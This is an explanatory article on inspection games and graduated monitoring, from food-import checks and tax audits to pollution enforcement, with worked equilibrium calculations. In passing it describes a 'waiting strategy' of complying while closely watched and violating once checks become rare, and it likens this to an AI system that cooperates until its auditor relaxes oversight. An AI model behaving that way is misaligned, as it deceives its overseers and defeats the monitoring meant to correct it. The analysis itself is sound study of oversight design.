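# Inspection games and strategic good behaviour under graduated monitoring

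## Graduated monitoring and the game theory it needs

Graduated monitoring means checking someone closely at first, checking less after a run of good results, and returning to close checks after a failure. The inspector is the party that pays for the checks. The agent is the party that may break a rule, and can be a person, a firm or a piece of software. A violation is any breach of the rule that benefits the agent if the inspector misses it. Inspectors like graduated monitoring because checks are expensive, and checking someone who complies finds nothing. But the agent usually knows the monitoring rule as well as the inspector does, and can plan around it.

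Australia's border checks on imported food are a simple case of graduated monitoring. The food-standards agency classes some foods as "risk food", meaning that they pose a medium or high risk to public health. Under the Department of Agriculture's *Imported Food Inspection Scheme*, inspectors start by checking every consignment of such a food. After five consecutive passes they check 25% of consignments, after a further 20 passes they check 5%, and a single failure brings the rate back to 100%. The *Imported Food Control Regulations 2019* require random selection at the two lower rates, and an officer must reasonably believe that the food complies before the rate drops to 5%. As made in 2019, the regulations let a source that has failed return to the 5% rate after five consecutive passes at the 25% rate, while a newcomer needs 20.

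All of this is public. Suppose an exporter could save money by shipping food that would fail inspection. Inspectors would certainly find it during the first five consignments. At the 25% rate, the exporter needs about 80 consignments on average to collect 20 inspected passes, and each bad consignment has a one-in-four chance of being caught. At the 5% rate, a bad consignment has a 95% chance of escaping inspection, and the chance that ten in a row escape is about 60%. An exporter that intends to ship bad food therefore has a reason to wait for the 5% rate. Whether waiting is profitable depends on what the exporter loses when the rate goes back up, and how soon that happens.

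The audit rate, written *a*, is the probability that the inspector checks the agent in a given period. The trial period is the closely monitored stage at the start. Graduation is the move to lighter monitoring, and demotion is the return to heavier monitoring or the loss of status. The residual audit rate is the audit rate that still applies after graduation, which is 5% for Australian risk food.

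Similar rules exist in many fields. The Department of Agriculture also applies one to dried fruit, nuts and other plant and animal products through its *Compliance-Based Intervention Scheme (CBIS)*. School inspectorates return sooner to schools they rated poorly, and workplace-safety regulators exempt some firms with good records from routine visits. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) extends the idea to software, proposing AI agents that earn wider permissions one skill at a time and lose them automatically when quality falls.

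### Two reasons for a clean record

An agent may pass its checks because it is disposed to comply and would do so unobserved, or because it calculates that complying is in its interest for now. While the audit rate is close to 100%, both kinds of agent comply and produce the same unbroken record of passes, so a longer trial at that rate does not help the inspector tell them apart. They behave differently when checks become rare, which is also when the inspector sees least of what they do.

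The distinction does not arise for machines, and some of the mathematics of graduated checking was developed for production lines. In 1943 H. F. Dodge published an inspection plan for continuous production. Inspectors check every item until a set number in a row are good, then check only a fraction, and go back to checking everything when they find a defect. Dodge showed that the plan caps the average share of defective items that leave the factory if the process is in "statistical control", which roughly means that defects occur at a stable rate. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that a different cap holds without that assumption.

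Suppose a plan requires five passes and then checks one item in four at random, and inspectors replace every defective item they find. If a process has a steady defect rate, at most about 10% of the items that leave will be defective, whatever the rate is, because frequent defects keep the process under full inspection. But a supplier that has read the plan can deliberately send good items whenever inspectors check everything and bad items whenever they don't, a pattern that a machine would follow only by chance. On average, three bad items get out before inspectors catch the fourth, and the supplier then sends five good ones to requalify, so three of every nine items that leave are bad, or 33%.

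An agent using the waiting strategy complies until monitoring relaxes and then violates. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) includes a version of this strategy in a model of how trust evolves, where trusting a partner means checking on it less. The paper compares the strategy to that of an AI system that cooperates until its developer or auditor relaxes oversight.

### Payoffs, equilibrium and commitment

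Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player likes an outcome, counting everything that matters to them, including embarrassment and dislike of risk. In *Game Theory*, Turocy and von Stengel (2003) give the example of an internet provider that chooses high or low quality while a customer decides whether to buy. High quality costs the provider more. In each cell, the provider's payoff comes first and the customer's second.

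| | Customer buys | Customer does not buy |
|---|---|---|
| High quality | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Low quality | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other player does. Low quality is the provider's best response whether the customer buys (3 rather than 2) or not (1 rather than 0). The customer can predict this, so her best response is not to buy. Low quality and no purchase therefore form a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. Each side gets 1, although both would get 2 in the top left cell.

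The better outcome is blocked because the contract cannot specify quality in a way anyone could verify. Economists call this moral hazard, or hidden action, where one party does something that affects another, who cannot observe or prove it. An uninspected agent is in the same position as the provider.

One solution is commitment. If the provider chooses first and the customer sees the choice before deciding, the provider picks high quality, she buys, and both get 2. The payoffs are the same as before, but the provider gains because it can no longer switch to low quality once she has decided. Thomas Schelling made this point central to the study of conflict, with examples such as a general who burns the bridges behind his own troops. *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for that year's economics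 prize, also describes Schelling's result that a threat can deter without being certain, provided the probability of carrying it out is high enough. This result applies directly to audits. For an inspector, commitment means being able to announce an audit rate and have others believe the inspector will keep to it.

### Why players randomise

Some games have no equilibrium in fixed choices. In another of Turocy and von Stengel's examples, a company licenses software to a customer who might break the terms. Cheating gives her a payoff of 10 if the company does not inspect and −90 if it does, while complying gives her 0. If the company never inspects, she cheats, so it wants to inspect. If it always inspects, she complies, but then inspecting wastes money, so the company stops and she cheats again.

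The players can avoid this circle by using mixed strategies, which choose among actions at random with set probabilities. John Nash proved in 1951 that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may use such strategies. If the company inspects one time in a hundred, cheating brings the customer 9 on average, so she cheats. If it inspects one time in five, cheating brings her −10 on average, so she complies. The equilibrium rate lies between these, where she expects the same payoff from cheating as from complying.

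*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) defines an inspection game as a situation in which an inspector with limited resources verifies that someone keeps to legal obligations which that person has an incentive to break. According to *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), work on these games began with arms control in the 1960s and has since spread to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance. In von Stengel's 2014 model, the agent can observe when inspections happen, but the inspector learns of a violation only by inspecting in the period when it happens.

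### Repetition and the weight of the future

A graduated scheme depends on future interaction because its rewards and punishments come later. In a repeated game, the players play the same game over and over, and each can react to what happened before. Suppose the internet provider and the customer meet every month. The customer learns the quality after each purchase and keeps buying until the first month of low quality, after which she never buys again.

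The provider now has to compare money today with money later. The discount factor, δ, is the weight a player puts on a payoff one period later, relative to the same payoff now. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 next month counts as 0.9 today, and a payoff of 1 in two months counts as 0.81. A payoff of 1 every month for ever, starting now, adds up to 1/(1 − δ) = 10. High quality for ever is therworth 2 × 10 = 20 to the provider. Switching to low quality brings 3 this month and 1 in every later month, which is worth 3 + 9 = 12. The provider therefore keeps the quality high, as it would for any δ above one half, but a provider with a δ below one half would switch to low quality.

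This kind of good behaviour is purely calculated, and it can break down if both sides know which month is the last. The provider has nothing to lose in that month and cuts quality. The customer foresees this and does not buy, so the month before becomes the last one that matters, and the same reasoning applies back to the first month. Real players are rarely so sure of each other. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites a 1982 result by Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does. If they repeat the game often enough, a little uncertainty about each other's payoffs sustains cooperation most of the time, so the players would have excellent records before conflict breaks out in the last couple of rounds.

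According to the Academy, cooperation is also harder to sustain when players observe each other's behaviour only after a delay. Cutting the audit rate creates such a delay. If an inspector checks 5% of periods instead of all of them, catching an agent that violates in every period takes 20 periods on average instead of one.

### Hidden action and hidden type

Moral hazard concerns an agent's actions. A separate problem is that the inspector cannot see the agent's type, which is a lasting trait such as being reliably honest or being strategic. A car insurer faces both problems because it cannot watch how carefully a customer drives once the policy is in force, and it cannot tell at the outset whether the customer is a good driver.

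An inspector can address hidden action with incentives, such as penalties, rewards and a high enough audit rate, but needs evidence about the agent's disposition to address hidden type. If every agent were strategic and the inspector knew it, the inspector would learn nothing from a clean record, and only the incentives still in force would keep the agent honest. Penalties would have no effect if every agent had a fixed disposition, and the inspector would have to rely on the record alone. A graduated scheme is meant to use the same checks for both purposes, which can conflict because monitoring heavy enough to make every agent comply also hides the differences between agents.

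A strategic agent in its trial period knows its own type and can either act on it now, at the risk of revealing it, or conceal it and gain more later. Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns worked on a similar problem between 1965 and 1968, while studying arms-control negotiations in which one player knows something its opponent does not.

### A running example

All the calculations below use the same round numbers, which were chosen for easy arithmetic and do not come from any real scheme.

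| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| g | the agent's gain from a violation | 10 |
| F | the penalty if an inspection catches the violation | 40 |
| c | the cost of one inspection | 2 |
| R | the inspector's gain from catching a violation | 20 |
| δ | the discount factor | 0.9 |
| v | the value of status: what graduated status is worth to a complying agent per period, beyond what it would have after demotion | 5 |

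In the stage game, which is played once each period, the agent complies or violates and the inspector inspects or does not. A complying agent gets 0 whether or not it is inspected. A violator gets g = 10 without an inspection and g − F = −30 with one, since an inspection always detects a violation. Compared with not inspecting, an inspection lowers the inspector's payoff by 2 if the agent complied and raises it by a net 18 if the agent violated. These figures exclude the harm that a violation does whether or not it is detected. That harm affects how much deterrence is worthwhile, but not whether a particular inspection yields a net gain.

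Status has value beyond the stage-game payoffs, so a graduated agent has something to lose besides F. For an importer, this might be faster clearance at the port, and for an employee, more discretion. For some agents, it is unclear what the loss would be. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that AI agents do not inherently respond to reputation or face penalties the way human decision makers do.

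The first questions are how often the inspector must check in a single period and why it should check at random. Over several periods, can an audit rate that depends on the agent's record deter more violations with the same number of inspections? When does an agent gain from the waiting strategy, and how much can the inspector infer from a clean record if the agent might be using that strategy? The inspector must also choose between surprise checks and scheduled reviews, and decide whether unpredictable checks should continue after graduation. Whether people, firms and AI systems under real schemes behave like the calculating agent in the theory is an empirical question.

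## The inspection game: why checks are random and why commitment matters

According to *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996), the arms-control studies that founded the field, from about 1961 to 1968, concentrated on verifying a ban on nuclear tests. A seismic event might be an earthquake or a secret explosion, and inspectors could examine only a limited number of events to find out. Dresher modelled this problem as a game in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), written for RAND, an American research organisation. In his game, the inspector may examine a fixed number of events out of a longer series. The events could also be items from an assembly line, inspected under a treaty that limits weapons production.

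Von Stengel describes two changes that Michael Maschler made to Dresher's model in 1966. Maschler assumed that a caught violation is bad for both sides, because it means the inspection regime has failed, and he let the inspector announce its strategy in advance. The 2002 survey by Avenhaus and colleagues treats limited inspections and announced strategies as two of the field's main topics.

### Solving the one-shot game

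Suppose the inspector and the agent meet once and choose at the same time. The running example's numbers give the following payoffs, with the agent's listed first.

| | Inspector inspects | Inspector does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Agent complies | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |
| Agent violates | −30, 18 | 10, 0 |

In every cell, one player would want to change its choice, as in the software-licence example, so the game has no equilibrium in fixed choices.

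The game does have an equilibrium in mixed strategies. A player randomises only if its options are equally good, and this condition is enough to find both probabilities. The agent gets 0 from complying and 10 − 40*a* from violating, where *a* is the audit rate. These payoffs are equal when *a* = g/F = 10/40 = 25%. The inspector gets 0 from staying away and 20*q* − 2 from inspecting, where *q* is the probability that the agent violates. These are equal when *q* = c/R = 2/20 = 10%.

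So the inspector checks 25% of the time, the agent violates 10% of the time, and nine inspections in ten find nothing. The timing of the checks has to be unpredictable. If the inspector checked every fourth period, it would do as many inspections, but an agent that knew the pattern would violate in the other three.

Although the agent is indifferent between violating and complying, it sticks to a 10% violation rate because any other rate would change what the inspector does. If the agent violated 20% of the time, each inspection would bring a net gain of 2 on average, and the inspector would inspect every time. If it violated 5% of the time, inspections would bring a net loss on average, and the inspector would stop. No individual agent has to randomise, because an inspector that meets agents at random faces the same problem if one agent in ten always violates and the other nine never do.

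Real inspections sometimes miss violations. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) gives the equilibrium when an inspection catches a violator only with some probability. The audit rate and the violation rate are both inversely proportional to that probability. If inspections in the running example had only a 50% chance of catching a violation, the audit rate would have to rise to 50%, and the agent would violate 20% of the time.

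### The penalty paradox

The audit rate g/F depends only on the agent's payoffs, and the violation rate c/R depends only on the inspector's, so changing one side's payoffs changes what the other side does.

| | Audit rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Running example | 25% | 10% |
| Penalty doubled (F = 80) | 12.5% | 10% |
| Agent's gain doubled (g = 20) | 50% | 10% |
| Inspection cost halved (c = 1) | 25% | 5% |
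| Inspector's gain from a catch halved (R = 10) | 25% | 20% |

The second row, where the penalty doubles, is the surprising one. If the inspector kept checking 25% of the time, the agent would lose 10 on average from a violation, so it would always comply. But then the inspector would find nothing and would check less. In the new equilibrium, the inspector checks half as often, and the agent violates at the same rate as before. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls this the "strategic incentive effect".

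The political scientist George Tsebelis brought this argument into the study of crime in 1989, and a year later published an article called "Penalty Has No Impact on Crime". He was arguing against the economic theory of crime that Gary Becker formalised in 1968. Becker's criminal weighs the gain from a crime against the penalty and a given probability of detection, so a heavier penalty always makes crime less attractive. Tsebelis called this reasoning the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) describes the fallacy as treating a game against an adversary as if it were one person's decision problem.

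Tsebelis's conclusion depends on R staying the same when F changes. In the game that Kolokoltsov and colleagues analyse, the inspector collects the fine, so a higher fine also makes catching a violator more valuable. If the inspector's gain from a catch equalled F in the running example, the violation rate would be 2/40 = 5%, and doubling F would halve it to 2.5%. The paradox is therefore weaker for inspectorates that keep their fines, and for inspectors who care more about catching an offence when the law treats it as serious.

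William Bianco raised another objection in 1990. As Rauhut and Junker (2009) summarise it in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, the agent could agree not to violate and the inspector not to inspect. Such an agreement can be an equilibrium if they meet repeatedly, and higher penalties make it easier to sustain. Tsebelis replied that such agreements are unrealistic, and Rauhut and Junker think them plausible only in small towns with few police officers.

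An inspector that runs a graduated scheme meets the same agent repeatedly, so the objection deserves more attention there. But the agent may have nothing to lose by breaking an agreement to comply without inspections. In the running example, it gets 0 under the agreement and an average of 0 in the mixed equilibrium, so it can break the agreement, gain 10, and be no worse off afterwards. In *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game*, Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2015) found the same problem in a similar game between an employer and an employee, and showed that an agreement can still hold if the employer lets the employee shirk occasionally.

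With δ = 0.9, the agent in the running example would need at least one free violation every seven periods. That violation rate of at least 14% is worse for the inspector than the 10% it would have without an agreement. An agreement that allows no violations works only if the agent has something else to lose, such as its graduated status.

### Laboratory tests

Rauhut and Junker tested the paradox with 196 people at the University of Leipzig. Participants first earned money in a quiz. The computer put them into groups of four, with two people who could steal from each other and two inspectors who each watched one of them. The groups changed in each of the 30 periods. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. An inspection cost 5 points and earned the inspector 10 if it revealed a theft. The penalty was 6 points for half of the periods and 25 for the other half, starting low in the first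 experiment and high in the second.

The table gives the range that contains the middle half of the average rates per period.

| | Equilibrium | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections, low penalty | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspections, high penalty | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |
| Thefts, low penalty | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Thefts, high penalty | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |

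The theory is half right here. Inspectors did inspect less when the penalty was high, as Tsebelis would expect, but they cut back much less than the equilibrium requires, and thefts fell too. Under the high penalty, stealing is worthwhile only if the inspection rate is below 20%, and the actual rate was well above that. Under the low penalty, stealing is worthwhile at any rate below 83%, and the actual rate was well below that. Most of the deterrent effect seems to come from inspectors being slow to take advantage of the high penalty by inspecting less.

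Rauhut and Junker then simulated players who learn from experience but whose decisions are partly random. The simulation matched the data when chance had about half the weight in those decisions. They conclude that punishment deters because people are less rational than the theory assumes, but acknowledge that the simulation results depend on the kind of randomness they chose.

In the experiment by Nosenzo and colleagues, an employee chose whether to work or shirk while an employer chose whether to inspect. In the one-shot equilibrium, the employer inspects 75% of the time and the employee shirks 75% of the time. Employers actually inspected 70% of the time, close to the equilibrium, but employees shirked only about 46% of the time. The game was repeated, which allows other equilibria, so this result doesn't clearly refute the one-shot theory.

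Some of the employers could also pay a small amount to punish or reward the employee after each round. A selfish employer would never pay, so the theory predicts no change in shirking. But shirking fell to 29% both when employers could punish after an inspection and when they could reward after one. It fell to 15% when they could reward without inspecting. The 15% figure may not apply to inspectors in general, because these employers could tell from their own payoffs whether the employee had worked.

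An earlier paper by the same team, *Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014), compared fines with bonuses. If the inspector collects the fines and pays the bonuses, the equilibrium formula oddly predicts that bonuses increase violations, because they make it more expensive to inspect someone who has complied. The paper found that fines did deter violations, while bonuses had a much weaker effect than the theory predicts.

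In *Opening the Black Box*, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) ran an experiment on what potential offenders believe about inspections, with 675 people in groups of three. One person in each group could take 1,500 points that would otherwise go to the German Red Cross. Another, the enforcer, chose a detection probability between 25% and 85% and paid more for a higher one. In some groups a participant set the penalty, and in others a computer drew it at random. The potential taker saw the penalty but not the detection probability.

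When a participant had set the penalty, enforcers chose more detection at higher penalties, the opposite of what the paradox predicts. Friehe and colleagues explain this by assuming that enforcers value a catch more when the penalty is heavier, so R rises with F. But potential takers expected, on average, about the same detection probability at every penalty, and they took the money less often when the penalty was higher. They behaved much like Becker's criminals, who take the probability of detection as given.

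### Does imitation resolve the paradox?

Ishikawa and Fontanari drop the assumption that anyone calculates an equilibrium. In their model, citizens and inspectors copy more successful members of their own group. If both populations are very large, crime and inspections rise and fall in endless cycles, but the average crime rate over a cycle is still c/R, so the paradox remains.

Small populations behave differently because chance eventually eliminates one of the behaviours, and people who only copy others can't bring it back. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, with 100,000 runs for each setting. Crime nearly always died out when the penalty was either very large or only slightly larger than the gain from crime. At penalties in between, the population was much more likely to end up entirely criminal.

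This is a weaker resolution than the paper's title suggests. The paper attributes the effect of large penalties to inspectors adapting slowly, and they adapt slowly because the model divides every payoff difference by the largest one in the game. Real inspectors have no obvious reason to learn more slowly when penalties rise. The effect also disappears when inspectors are very scarce, and the outcome then depends on whether the initial crime rate is above or below c/R. If it is below, inspectors stop inspecting and crime takes over.

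### Announcing the audit rate

Becker and Tsebelis disagree about whether the inspector's audit rate stays fixed when the agent's behaviour changes. Becker's assumption that it does holds when the inspector can commit to a rate. Game theorists call this inspector leadership, since the inspector moves first and the agent responds.

If the inspector announces an inspection rate of 26% and the agent believes it, the agent expects 10 − 10.4 = −0.4 from a violation, so it complies in every period. The inspector then loses 0.26 × 2 = 0.52 per period on inspections that never find a violation. Without the announcement, the gains from catching violations would have offset the inspections on average, but the agent would have violated 10% of the time. Committing is therefore worthwhile if each violation does more than 0.52 / 0.10 = 5.2 of harm.

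The margin above 25% can be as small as the inspector likes. Von Stengel shows that in the equilibrium of the leadership game, the inspector announces exactly the old rate, g/F, and the agent complies even though it is indifferent. If the agent did anything else, the inspector could raise the rate slightly and make complying strictly better for it. The agent gets the same payoff as before, so the whole benefit of the announcement goes to the inspector.

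In practice an inspector should leave more room than that, because it rarely knows the agent's gain exactly. If the inspector in the running example announced a rate of 24%, the agent would violate in every period, since each violation would bring it 0.4 on average. If the gain might be as high as 15, the inspector has to announce more than 37.5% to be safe.

Commitment also makes the penalty useful again. With F = 80, an announced inspection rate of 13% is enough for full compliance, which costs the inspector 0.26 per period instead of 0.52. If the inspector can manage a rate of only 20%, raising the penalty from 40 to 60 moves the agent from always violating to never violating.

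However, the inspector has a reason to break its word. Once the agent believes the announcement and complies, every inspection costs 2 and finds nothing, so the inspector would save 2 by skipping today's. An agent that understands this won't believe a bare announcement, and the two sides are back in the mixed equilibrium.

Several arrangements can make the commitment credible. Maschler's inspector uses a roulette wheel, and von Stengel's uses a randomising device whose probabilities the agent can verify. A law or treaty can take the decision away from the inspector, as Australia's food regulations do when they require random selection at the reduced rates. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, assume that the inspector notifies the other side of its safeguards procedures in advance. An organisation can also pay its inspectors for each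 inspection, whatever they find, so that a long run of clean results gives them no reason to stop.

Agents can check the inspector's record too, but this works better at high rates than at low ones. An agent that expects 26 visits in 100 periods and gets 13 has good reason to think the inspector is cheating. At an announced rate of 5%, it would expect five visits, and two or three could easily be luck. Inspectors that want agents to believe in a low rate may therefore have to publish combined figures for all agents. Publishing only the penalty is unlikely to help, because participants in Friehe and colleagues' experiment inferred almost nothing about detection from the penalty.

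### Many periods and few inspections

So far the inspector could inspect whenever it was willing to pay for it. In Dresher's game, the inspector has a fixed number of inspections to use over a longer period, and the agent can see each one. The agent violates at most once. The simplest version is zero-sum, so whatever one side gains, the other loses. The inspector gets +1 for catching the violation, −1 for missing it, and 0 if the agent never violates.

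Solving such a game starts with the last period. With one period and one inspection left, the inspector uses the inspection, the agent complies, and the value to the inspector is 0. With one period and no inspections left, the agent violates without risk of being caught, and the value is −1.

Now take two periods and one inspection. These are the inspector's payoffs, depending on what happens in the first period:

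| | Agent complies | Agent violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | −1 | +1 |
| Inspector waits | 0 | −1 |

The top left cell is −1 because the inspector has used its only inspection, so the agent will violate in the second period. If the inspector inspects with probability *p*, it gets −*p* when the agent complies and *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 when the agent violates. These are equal at *p* = 1/3, and the value of the game is −1/3. By a similar calculation, the agent violates in the first period with probability 1/3.

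The inspector catches a violation with probability 1/9 and misses one with probability 4/9. No violation occurs in the remaining 4/9 of cases. Half of the missed violations happen in the second period, after the agent has watched the inspector use its only inspection.

With three periods and one inspection, only one cell changes. If the inspector waits and the agent complies, they go on to the two-period game, which is worth −1/3. The inspector now gets −*p* − (1 − *p*)/3 if the agent complies in the first period and 2*p* − 1 if it violates. These are equal at *p* = 1/4, which gives the game a value of −1/2. The inspector uses its inspection in the first period with probability 1/4, in the second with probability 1/4, and in the third with probability 1/2. It tends to hold the inspection back because an unused inspection still deters violations.

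The agent's ability to count visits makes a large difference. If the agent couldn't see visits, an inspector with one inspection for two periods could pick either period with equal probability. A violation would then be as likely to fail as to succeed, and the value would be 0 instead of −1/3. With one inspection for three periods, the value would be −1/3 instead of −1/2.

The same thing happens with the payoffs of the running example. One inspection in four periods is an average rate of 25%, which would be just enough to deter the agent if each period carried its own 25% risk. But it isn't enough if the agent knows there will be exactly one visit and can see when it happens. By von Stengel's formulas, the inspector's best plan is then to inspect in each of the first three periods with probability 1/7 and in the last with probability 4/7. Even under this plan, ignoring discounting, the agent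 can expect to gain about 4.3 from a single violation, for example by waiting for the visit and violating afterwards if any periods remain.

von Stengel extends Dresher's game to an agent that wants to violate several times, with a different reward each time. His example is a series of thefts of nuclear material, where the most valuable theft may be the one that completes a bomb. The game ends when the inspector catches a violation, but the agent keeps what it gained earlier. One would expect the inspector to need to know how many thefts have already succeeded, and it has no way to find out about periods it didn't inspect.

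The inspector does not need this information, because the best audit rate depends only on how many periods and inspections are left. With three periods, one inspection and equal stakes, the inspector checks the first period with probability 1/4 whether the agent plans one violation or two, but the agent violates in that period with probability 1/4 if it plans one violation and 5/12 if it plans two. Von Stengel proves that the inspector can ignore the past in this way only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward. If the penalty were the same whatever the reward, the best audit rate would depend on violations the inspector never saw.

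He also adds commitment, following Maschler. The inspector announces the same probabilities as before, and the agent complies as long as any inspections remain. In the example with two periods and one inspection, if a caught violation is half as bad for the inspector as a missed one, the agent violates at some point with probability 7/9 without commitment and 1/3 with it. The 1/3 is the chance that the inspector uses its inspection in the first period, leaving none for the second. Commitment can't help after the last inspection, because the agent then knows there will be no more.

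As a possible remedy, which von Stengel mentions as an extension, a treaty could fix an overall frequency of inspections instead of a number, and use a public randomising device. If each period has an independent 25% chance of an inspection, the agent can't use one period's outcome to predict the next, so it never knows that it is safe. The average cost is the same as for one inspection every four periods, but the inspector needs a flexible budget, because it will have to carry out two or more inspections in about a quarter of all four-period stretches and none in almost a third.

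## Audit rates that depend on the agent's record

A constant audit rate of just over 25% deters the agent in the running example. If the inspector instead raises the rate after a failed inspection, a violation also leaves the agent worse off in later periods. Enforcement leverage is the extra deterrence from the prospect of closer monitoring, beyond the immediate penalty.

The idea began with income tax. In 1982, Landsberger and Meilijson proposed penalties that depend on a taxpayer's record, and in 1984 Greenberg proposed sorting taxpayers into groups with different audit rates. Harrington adapted their work to pollution control in 1988, as Heyes (2000) recounts in the survey *Implementing Environmental Regulation*.

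### Harrington's puzzle

Harrington wanted to explain why firms seemed to obey pollution rules most of the time even though regulators hardly enforced them. By Becker's reasoning, a firm violates whenever complying costs more than the expected penalty. Heyes repeats Harrington's figures for Connecticut, where the authorities issued notices for about 800 violations in an average year but imposed penalties in only 21 cases. The penalties averaged $221, so the total came to less than $6 per known violation.

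Official figures may overstate compliance because regulators usually count a firm as compliant until they can show otherwise. Heyes cites a 1979 estimate by the US General Accounting Office that only 3% of the sources listed as fully compliant with air-pollution limits really were. An early White House study found that 65% of industrial sources broke the limits, but that sources were in violation only 11% of the time. Many firms apparently violated the limits occasionally and complied otherwise, which is similar to the pattern Harrington's model produces.

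The model is for regulators who can't simply raise the fine. Many US states capped penalties for environmental violations, for example at $5,000 a day, and a very large fine that regulators rarely imposed could look capricious.

### Two groups and three policies

In Harrington's model, the inspector divides firms into a good group and a watched group, which faces more frequent inspections and heavier fines. A firm that fails an inspection in the good group moves to the watched group. A firm that passes an inspection in the watched group returns to the good group with a set probability. Uninspected firms stay in their group.

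A firm saves its compliance cost whenever it violates, so this cost corresponds to g in the running example. The firm does best to always comply if the cost is low and to never comply if it is high. At intermediate costs, it does best to violate in the good group and comply in the watched group.

Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the model in a laboratory. They used larger numbers than the running example and a different fine for each group.

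| | Good group | Watched group |
|---|---|---|
| Audit rate | 20% | 50% |
| Fine | 50 | 300 |
| Average fine per violation | 10 | 150 |
| After a failed inspection | move to the watched group | stay |
| After a passed inspection | stay | 90% chance of return |

Suppose complying costs 200 per period and δ = 0.9. Let G and W be the total discounted costs, starting in the good group and the watched group, of an agent that complies only when watched. In the good group, it pays an average fine of 10 and has a 20% chance of demotion. In the watched group, it pays 200 and has a 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% chance of return. This gives two equations:

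G = 10 + 0.9 × (0.8G + 0.2W)

W = 200 + 0.9 × (0.45G + 0.55W)

The solution is G ≈ 599 and W ≈ 877. The other two policies cost more from either starting point.

| Policy | Starting in the good group | Starting in the watched group |
|---|---|---|
| Comply only in the watched group | 599 | 877 |
| Never comply | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Always comply | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The agent complies in the watched group although the average fine for a violation there is only 150. Violating once would save it 200 − 150 = 50, but it would give up a 45% chance of leaving the group. Leaving is worth 877 − 599, or about 277, and happens one period later, so the chance is worth 0.9 × 0.45 × 277 ≈ 112. This amount, the enforcement leverage, is greater than the saving of 50.

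Once back in the good group, the agent violates in every period until an inspection catches it. Demotion is a weak threat because its only cost to the agent is having to comply. An agent that always complied would pay 200 per period in either group, so demotion would cost it nothing. Violating once in the good group would save it 200 and add only 10 in fines on average. The inspector can therefore get compliance in the good group only from agents whose compliance cost is 10 or less, unless graduated status has some other value that even a complying agent would lose if demoted.

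### How much leverage there is

Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, derives the highest compliance cost at which an agent still complies in the watched group. For Harrington's scheme, the formula is

a₂F₂ + δ × a₂u × (a₂F₂ − a₁F₁) / (1 − δ + δa₁)

where a₁ and F₁ are the audit rate and fine in the good group, a₂ and F₂ are those in the watched group, and *u* is the probability of return after a pass. The first term is the average fine for a violation in the watched group, which would be the limit if the agent's record had no effect. The rest is leverage.

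In the example, the fraction at the end is 140/0.28 = 500, the value of being in the good group to an agent that never complies. Complying once gives the agent a 45% chance of returning to that group next period, which is worth 0.9 × 0.45 × 500 = 202.5. The limit is therefore 150 + 202.5 = 352.5, more than twice the average fine. If only 10% of those who passed an inspection could return, the leverage would fall to 22.5 and the limit to 172.5. An agent with a compliance cost of 200 would then never comply.

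In this example, leverage makes the agent comply in only 31% of periods, because it spends about 69% of its time in the good group and complies only on probation. The inspector could raise the compliance rate by making it harder to return to the good group. If 23% of passes led to return instead of 90%, the agent would still comply on probation and would spend about 63% of its time there. Below about 22%, it would stop complying altogether. Longer probation therefore increases compliance until it becomes so long that the agent no longer tries to get out.

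The same mechanism works in the running example. Suppose the fine is 40 in both groups, the good group's audit rate is 5%, and an agent in the watched group always returns to the good group after passing an inspection. Auditing the watched group at 16% is then enough to make the agent comply there, whereas a constant audit rate would have to be at least 25%. But the agent violates whenever it is in the good group, which is about three quarters of the time.

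### Checking where violations are rare

Harrington's scheme needs more commitment from the inspector than a constant audit rate does. The agent in the example violates whenever it is in the good group and complies whenever it is in the watched group, so inspections catch violations only in the good group. An inspector that chose afresh each period, as in the one-shot inspection game, would move its inspections to the good group, and agents in the watched group would then have no reason to comply.

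Heyes points out that citizen lawsuits against polluters, which US law allows, could also reduce compliance if the regulator is deliberately tolerating some violations. Suppose lawsuits raised the average cost of a violation in the good group from 10 to 120. The agent would still find complying there too expensive, but returning to the good group would no longer be much of a reward. From the watched group, complying until it returned would cost the agent about 1,527 in total, compared with 1,500 for never complying, so its compliance would fall from 31% of periods to zero.

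Tolerance can be useful across areas of regulation as well as over time. *Regulatory dealing* (Heyes and Rickman, 1999) offers another explanation of Harrington's puzzle, in which a regulator deals with the same firm in several areas at once. In Heyes's example, complying costs the firm 15 in each of two areas and the maximum penalty is 10 in each, so a regulator that punished every violation would get no compliance. If the regulator instead ignores violations in one area in return for compliance in the other, the firm accepts, because it pays 15 rather than two penalties of 10. But the same offer would make a firm with costs below 10 in both areas comply less.

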